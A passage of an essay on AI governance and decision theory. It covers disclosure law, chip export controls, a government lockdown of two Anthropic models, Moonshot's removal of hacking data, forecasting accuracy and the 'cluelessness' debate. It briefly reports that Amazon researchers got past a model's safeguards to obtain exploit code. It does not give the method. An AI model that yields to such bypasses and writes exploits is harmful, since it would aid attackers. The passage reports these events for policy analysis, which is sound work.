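Betts judges a compromise partly by whether it lowers the aim or only the means. If the aim of SB 53 is still to prevent catastrophes, Wiener kept the aim and gave up most of the means, which is the kind of compromise Betts warned against. But the law itself has a smaller aim. It requires companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish, without setting a standard for how safe a model has to be. The remaining means seem adequate for that, and even partial disclosure is useful.

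Disclosure prevents a catastrophe only if somebody uses the information, and California's law leaves that to others. A regulator might write stricter rules after reading the incident reports, or a company might take more care because outsiders can compare its plan with a rival's. The smaller aim of requiring disclosure has made some progress beyond California, since New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

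The veto also did less lasting damage to Wiener's plans than the failed dismissal did to the plans of the OpenAI directors. He kept his seat and his allies and had learned what the governor would accept, so he could try again with a different bill.

### American chips and Chinese developers

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips without a license. Officials said they wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programs. A few weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim, saying the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced computing.

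Nvidia, the main supplier, designed a chip for China that fell just under the limits, and Washington banned it a year later. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had bought some, and it used 2,048 of them to train a model that came close to the leading American models at the end of 2024. Its engineers had found ways to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that year that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls hurt DeepSeek but also gave it a strong reason to become efficient.

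Other companies found ways to use chips they could not import. The rules covered shipping a chip to China, but a Chinese engineer could still rent the same chip in a data center in Malaysia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes this as one of two methods that helped Chinese developers compete. The other was distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model and of having access to Nvidia chips that the controls were supposed to keep from it.

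Washington also changed course. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to China.

The lead over Chinese developers has shrunk while the chip controls have been in force. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to ten months behind the leaders at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind in a more recent analysis. The controls may still have worked, since the gap might have closed completely without them, but nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with all the chips they wanted.

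In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says the aim is to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule now requires a license for advanced chips if a data center uses them to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for many shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials worry that dealers there will pass them on.

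The rule took effect on November 19. A week later The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

Doubling that interval would less than double Moonshot's lag behind the leaders. Suppose the American companies improve steadily, and each new Moonshot model is 5 months behind them at release. If Moonshot released a model every 6 months, its newest would be 8 months behind on average and 11 months behind just before its replacement. If it released one every 12 months, its newest would be 11 months behind on average and 17 at worst. The average lag would grow by 3 months, or by more if the shortage also made each model weaker.

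Even if the delay happens, it will be hard to say how much of it the rule caused. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had already missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, and one of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies getting better at preventing distillation. The source thought the new rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI has meanwhile made the same kind of adaptation as DeepSeek. It released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and says a new design lets this model match others three or four times as large.

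The United States can control who receives new chips much better than it can control what Chinese developers do when chips are scarce. Its restrictions have mostly worked, though some chips still get through. Whether scarcity gives the United States a lasting lead depends on how Chinese developers respond, and they keep finding substitutes, so each new rule has to address the last one they found.

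### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The quickest of these interventions took one evening. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations could use it to defend their software.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

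In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards, and that the government wanted the model locked down for perhaps a few weeks while it strengthened its own defenses. The official also said that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. But according to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details, and that nobody genuinely asked for its cooperation.

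The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot, could write the same demonstration.

If these tests are right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have done the same things that night with a Chinese model. Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and had good reason to play down the danger. The government may also have feared that the method would unlock more than Amazon had shown, but Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that other models lack.

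On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

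Beyond the filter, there is little evidence that the order reduced hacking. No public evidence shows whether the government used those weeks to strengthen its defenses. The order was much more effective as coercion, and it also influenced OpenAI, which it did not name. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

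That looks a lot like licensing, which Trump's executive order of June 2 expressly declined to create. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, the center's technology policy director, Adam Conner, argues that a "voluntary" program isn't voluntary when companies have seen what happened to a company that refused. The administration reportedly finished the program's rules in August but did not publish them. In October, Conner was still asking which models the rules covered, in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

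It is hard to say whether the administration intended this, because its aims kept changing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump first delayed an order on voluntary reporting because he feared it would threaten America's lead over China. He then signed a weaker order that ruled out licensing, and ten days later his administration imposed the export controls.

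One result of the order was almost certainly unintended. The administration was also running a program to sell American AI abroad, and a technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to products that Washington could switch off. That is only a prediction from someone with an interest in the matter, but the order gave those customers a real example of that risk.

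### A company that changed its own model

Moonshot attempted something much smaller when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company said it did not want the release to advance the cyberattack capabilities of freely available models. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and Moonshot can't take it back.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at hacking as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it to attack. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

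It then tested two versions, one trained with the material and one without. Each received a short hint and the code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
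| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material left in | 90.5% |

These figures come from Moonshot's own test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the comparison with DeepSeek. The model's score had risen 57 points above its predecessor's, and removing the material reversed about a sixth of that gain. Someone who hoped for a harmless model would call this a failure.

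Moonshot's stated aim was more modest, and by its own figures it succeeded. The new model would have beaten DeepSeek's with the material left in, but scored lower without it. Moonshot could measure the effect of the removal because it also had a version of the same model with the material left in. The five larger attempts had no such comparison, and people still argue about what would have happened without OpenAI or the chip controls.

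The process had few steps, and Moonshot controlled all of them. It chose the data, trained the model and ran the test, and no employee, governor or foreign rival had to cooperate. But Moonshot's control ended when it released the model. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further on the kind of material Moonshot took out, so preventing actual attacks would depend on what those people do.

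The table sets each effect against the one that people intended.

| Attempt | Intended result | Link that held | Link that broke or remains unproven | Did it have the intended effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding OpenAI and Anthropic | Careful companies make AI safer | Both became leaders, and rivals adopted similar safety policies | Rivals responded to their lead by going faster | In part |
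| Dismissing Altman | A chief executive the board can oversee | The board removed him | Employees and Microsoft would not accept it | No, mostly the opposite |
| SB 1047, then SB 53 | Preventing catastrophes, then disclosure | The second bill became law | Someone has to act on what companies disclose | Yes for disclosure, unknown for safety |
| Chip export controls | A large American lead | Advanced chips became harder for Chinese companies to get | Chinese companies rented chips, distilled models and became more efficient | Some delay, of unknown size |
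| Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Keeping hacking abilities from foreigners | Anthropic cut off access the same day | Weaker models could reportedly do what Amazon had shown | Unproven for hacking, though the government gained influence over releases |
| Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not advancing what open models can do in cyberattacks | The score fell below a rival open model's | Users can train the model further | Yes, by Moonshot's own test |

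## Can anyone know whether steering AI does more good than harm?

Anyone who wants to steer AI needs some idea of how fast it will advance, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated its pace. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Subject | Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
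|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
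| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | By October 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, underestimating how fast AI would progress. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, as what they expected within six months took between six and eighteen. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

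Forecasters were still caught off guard after several earlier surprises. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes that in the summer of 2026 the best forecasters still gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are a handful of famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September.

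### Planning with forecasts that run slow

A planner can correct for errors that mostly go one way. Suppose a government expects AI to gain some dangerous ability in four years and needs three years to set up an inspectorate. If the forecast is right, the government can wait a year before starting, and starting today would mean paying inspectors for one idle year. But if the ability arrives in two years, an inspectorate started today will open a year late, and one started next year will open two years late. Starting today is worthwhile if a year without protection would be much worse than a year of wasted salaries.

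The correction could stop working, though. Todd explains that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and that nobody knew in early 2025 whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other people did the same, the misses in the table have one cause, and a planner can learn much less from them than from five independent misses. If progress slows, forecasts that have been moved earlier will be too early. A planner who assumed that everything would come sooner would also have been wrong about jobs.

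Forecasting progress is also only part of the problem, because a strategist has to predict what his own actions will do. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. But about a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI systems what would happen *if* some event occurred, and they did significantly worse.

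Even a correct answer to that kind of question can mislead a government. Suppose accidents are more likely next year if a government pauses AI than if it doesn't. The pause may still prevent accidents, because governments are most likely to order one when AI already looks dangerous. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study how well AI can separate cause from correlation. In the game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real pause.

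### The unawareness argument

Even if forecasters solved these problems, and a government knew exactly how a pause would change the number of accidents over the next ten years, it wouldn't know whether the pause made the world better. That depends on everyone the pause affects, for as long as its effects last. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that nobody can judge this about any action, a case he first made in a series of essays in 2025.

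Anthony DiGiovanni writes for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them are impartial, giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live.

DiGiovanni starts with a standard for preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. A person must expect that an ideal version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give the preferred action a higher expected value (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). She doesn't have to be certain or do the sum herself. She can prefer a bet that wins on five numbers of a fair die to one that wins on a single number, without knowing which number will come up.

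He then argues that she can't meet this standard if she understands the outcomes too coarsely. The outcome "AI takes over" includes futures in which AI kills everyone, futures in which it treats people well, and many others. To give the whole group one value, she would have to decide how likely each future is, and she may have no good reason to choose one set of odds over another. If the choice of odds changes which action looks better, she has no grounds for expecting her ideal self to prefer either action or to rank them equally. DiGiovanni calls such actions incomparable, and thinks an informal best guess would be just as arbitrary as a precise number.

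The remaining premise is that our understanding is this coarse for every pair of actions. People can describe many possible outcomes only roughly, and others haven't occurred to anyone. He calls this unawareness. If all three premises are true, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, including doing nothing.

He supports the last premise partly by arguing that people trying to do good have repeatedly discovered something that reversed their conclusions. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from July 2026, his example is persuading people to eat less beef. This seems good for animals, but it could harm more of them if people eat chicken instead, because producing the same amount of meat takes far more chickens than cows.

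A questioner replied that he had known about this problem for years, and that some people had long worried that warnings about AI would draw attention to it and so make things worse. In his view, people had misjudged risks they already knew about. DiGiovanni answered that they had known about the risks only in outline, and might have taken them more seriously if they had been able to picture how the harm would happen. This answer makes the premise easier to defend, but it also leaves fewer mistakes that could count against it, because more of them can be classed as unawareness.

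### Pausing or continuing

One of DiGiovanni's examples is whether to pause AI development. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an essay responding to him, describes how a pause would give safety researchers and governments time to catch up. But reckless developers might ignore it, and careful ones might build up unreleased work and release it all at once when the pause ended.

Suppose the extra time is worth between 4 and 7 units, depending on how one weighs the possible outcomes, and the harm from reckless developers and sudden releases is between 2 and 6. A pause is then between 2 units worse than continuing (4 − 6) and 5 units better (7 − 2). An ordinary decision-maker might take the midpoint, 1.5, and support the pause. DiGiovanni would say that the decision-maker has no better reason to use the midpoint than any other figure in the range, so the argument doesn't establish which option is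 better. If the range were 1 to 5, a pause would be better on every defensible weighing, and the decision-maker could prefer it.

Having no ranking is different from having a tie, because any small point in favor of the pause would break a tie. Here, making the pause half a unit better only moves the range to between −1.5 and 5.5, which still includes both negative and positive values. DiGiovanni gives the example of an open letter for a pause that gains another 6,000 signatures. He thinks someone who had no idea whether a pause would help should still have no idea after that.

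He also made rough estimates for AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. In one version, this research makes it 2 percentage points less likely that AI takes over permanently and 1 point more likely that well-meaning humans stay in charge. If he values the AI's future at 0.7 and the humans' at 2, the research does slightly more good than harm (+0.0058). If he values the humans' future at only 0.2, because they might stop questioning their own values too soon, the same changes in who ends up in charge do more harm than good (−0.0122).

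These numbers are guesses, as he acknowledges. A critic can reject the low value if they are confident that a future run by well-meaning humans would be better than one run by a hostile AI. But they then have to defend that confidence about a civilization that may last millions of years and spread to other stars.

### Do unknown effects cancel out?

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a popular answer to worries like these. Almost anything people do will change who is born over the coming millennia, so any action might accidentally cause a catastrophe or prevent one. Since nobody has reason to expect one more than the other, the two possibilities cancel out, and people can base their decisions on the effects they can estimate.

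DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. A participant in *AMA* raised the example of an urn of biased coins, each with a grey side and a black side. For every coin that favors grey, another favors black by the same amount. DiGiovanni accepts that a coin drawn at random has exactly a half chance of landing on grey, because the urn is known to be symmetrical, but nobody knows whether the hidden effects of a pause are symmetrical. People may also notice some kinds of effect more readily than others, so the ones they have thought of may be a biased sample.

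MacAskill's answer seems right for effects like who is born. A pause would change when millions of people meet and have children, and we have no particular reason to expect the resulting people to be better or worse. His answer does much less to settle an argument with specific reasons on both sides, such as the one about reckless developers and extra time for research.

### Guesses that are slightly better than chance

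Another critic, Gregory Lewis, argues that a guess can be worth following even if it is only slightly better than chance. If an action will do either one unit of good or one unit of harm, and a person guesses correctly 51 percent of the time, following her guesses gains 0.02 units per decision on average. Some people forecast politics better than chance, and Lewis thinks they can probably also do slightly better than chance at judging which actions do good, because the tasks are similar.

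DiGiovanni argues that there is no direct evidence that people can judge whether steering AI does more good than harm. Tetlock could score 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons by counting the countries that had them, but nobody can count all the good and harm that an action does. Without scores, people can't tell whether their intuitions are accurate or reflect something else, such as which possibilities they find interesting.

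Lewis could fairly object that this reply demands evidence that can never exist. Scientists often infer things they can't observe from things they can. DiGiovanni doesn't rule out such inferences. In *AMA* he says that enough information and a good enough theory could in principle end the problem, and that advanced AI might help. But he doubts that better forecasts over a few years would be enough, because the distant future may depend on different causes.

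### Why eating a sandwich is different

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people face the same difficulty in everyday life. They can't model the consequences of ordinary choices exactly and are unaware of many possible outcomes, but nobody concludes that they should be clueless about everything.

DiGiovanni replies that the gaps matter when sensible ways of filling them in lead to different choices, as they do with a pause in AI. Someone deciding whether to eat a sandwich can't list every possible result either, but she knows roughly how food affects her and has eaten many sandwiches, so any sensible way of filling in the details leads to the same choice.

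A critic can ask how DiGiovanni knows that people are missing less about sandwiches than about AI, since nobody can measure what they haven't thought of. But people have long eaten sandwiches without harm, which is at least some evidence, and there is no such record for pauses in AI. The boundary is harder to place, and his test may not give a clear answer for decisions of intermediate scale, such as planning a city's water supply for 30 years.

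### Simulated agents that suspend judgment

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an entry in a 2026 competition for critics of the argument, tested it with a simulation. Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and a software engineer posted them. The simulated agents could choose among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, or a safe option worth zero. Trying a project gave an agent a noisy signal of its value. There were 300 runs of 500 steps each.

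One agent started with precise probabilities and updated them. Two others started with a wide range of probabilities, so at first they couldn't rank the projects. The cautious one stayed with the safe option unless a project looked good on every estimate in its range. The other picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out.

| Agent | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Precise probabilities | 661 |
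| Wide range, picks at random among options not ruled out | 670 |
| Wide range, stays with the safe option | 0 |

The cautious agent learned nothing because it never tried anything. The agent that picked at random did as well as the precise one, because its early choices gave it the information to rank the projects. The essay concludes that suspending judgment does little damage unless people treat it as a reason to do nothing.

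DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended doing nothing. In his view, impartial altruism gives no more support to inaction than to any other option. The agents also saw how well each project was doing, whereas people can't see the total consequences of their actions. The essay acknowledges this problem and simulates a single decision without feedback, in which acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

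Its last model is about whether exploring is worthwhile even if most of what people learn is bad news. An agent earns 1 unit per step by staying at home. If it enters an unfamiliar field, it earns 2 units per step if the field is good. If the field is bad, it loses 50 units once, plus the 1 unit it would have earned at home during that step. Over *T* steps, exploring either gains *T* units or loses 51 compared with staying at home, so it is better on average if the chance of a good field is above 51 ÷ (*T* + 51).

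| Steps available | Chance of a good field needed to justify exploring |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 500 | 9% |

An agent that knows only that the chance is between 15 and 90 percent should explore if it has 500 steps, because even a 15 percent chance is enough to justify exploring. With 100 steps, it cannot rank its options. DiGiovanni objected that nobody knows how long humanity has. He also pointed out that learning something new about a field is much easier than learning everything that might reverse the verdict, whereas the model assumes that one visit reveals everything that matters.

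### The winning essays

The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges awarded three prizes but withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and the other two, Jesse Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, had also written about cluelessness.

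Elliott Thornley won first place by arguing that some preferences are still justified even if DiGiovanni is right about imprecision. Suppose there are two defensible ways to weigh the evidence. A full pause scores 10 on one and 0 on the other, continuing scores 0 and 10, and a half-hearted pause scores 4 on both. Tossing a coin to choose between a full pause and continuing scores an average of 5 on both, so it beats the half-hearted pause. Clifton liked the argument but did not think it offered much guidance. The options it doesn't rule out may be best on one weighing and terrible on another, and he doubted that people could reliably identify them.

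Magnus Vinding objected that requiring an option to win on every weighing lets one extreme estimate prevent any verdict. He suggested measuring how strongly the estimates favor an option, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the pause example, if continuing counts as exactly 0, dividing the midpoint of 1.5 by the half-width of 3.5 gives 0.43 in favor of pausing.

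Clifton worried that nobody can say exactly where such ranges end. If the worst estimate for a pause is −6 instead of −2, the midpoint falls to −0.5 and the measure slightly favors continuing. Vinding's measure is less sensitive than DiGiovanni's rule to a single extreme estimate, but someone still has to decide which estimates are too extreme to include.

An author using the name "Impartial Partially" defended bracketing, which means basing decisions on the effects we aren't clueless about. In this version, we should take an action if it is better for some people and we can't say whether it is better or worse for everyone else. DiGiovanni found the approach promising, but he doubts it would settle many real choices. Even a donation to fight malaria will probably turn out well for some people in the distant future and badly for others.

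*From Cluelessness to Clarity* proposes comparing the worst that could happen under each option. If AI development continues, a dangerous system might come into use before anyone notices the problem. If it pauses, a reckless developer might build the same system anyway. These outcomes are equally bad in the essay's assessment, so its rule gives no reason to prefer continuing or pausing.

### Reaching a limited aim

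DiGiovanni's conclusion is about the sum of an action's effects on everyone, for all time. A person can accept it and still be very good at achieving a narrower goal.

Suppose a hospital's AI system for ordering medicines occasionally orders ten times the right dose. An engineer adds a check that blocks any order above a safe limit. She can test it on old orders and see whether the overdoses stop. She can know that her check works without having a view about the distant future.

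It is less clear whether this makes the whole world better. An overdose she prevented might otherwise have led to strict national rules that saved thousands of people, or to a panic that kept useful AI out of hospitals for years. DiGiovanni would say she can't weigh all such possibilities. But she has a duty to the patients, and he accepts that honesty, compassion and other moral commitments can guide people even when they can't judge the total consequences of their actions.

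DiGiovanni and Betts's skeptic therefore doubt different things. The skeptic thinks actions rarely produce the results people intend. DiGiovanni can accept that they often do and still ask how anyone knows the intended result is good overall. For example, Moonshot achieved its aim, by its own test, when it removed hacking material from its model's training, but DiGiovanni could still ask whether that result was good overall.

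People who limit their aim can also claim less for it. Campaigners who want to steer AI for the sake of all future generations can't answer DiGiovanni by pointing to accidents they have prevented. A government that orders a pause to protect its own citizens over the next ten years has an easier case to make, because it can look for evidence that the pause would make them safer. It still has no reason to ignore later harms it can foresee. The Americans who armed the Afghan guerrillas achieved their aim of getting the Soviet army out, but they could still have asked what the guerrillas would do with the weapons afterward.
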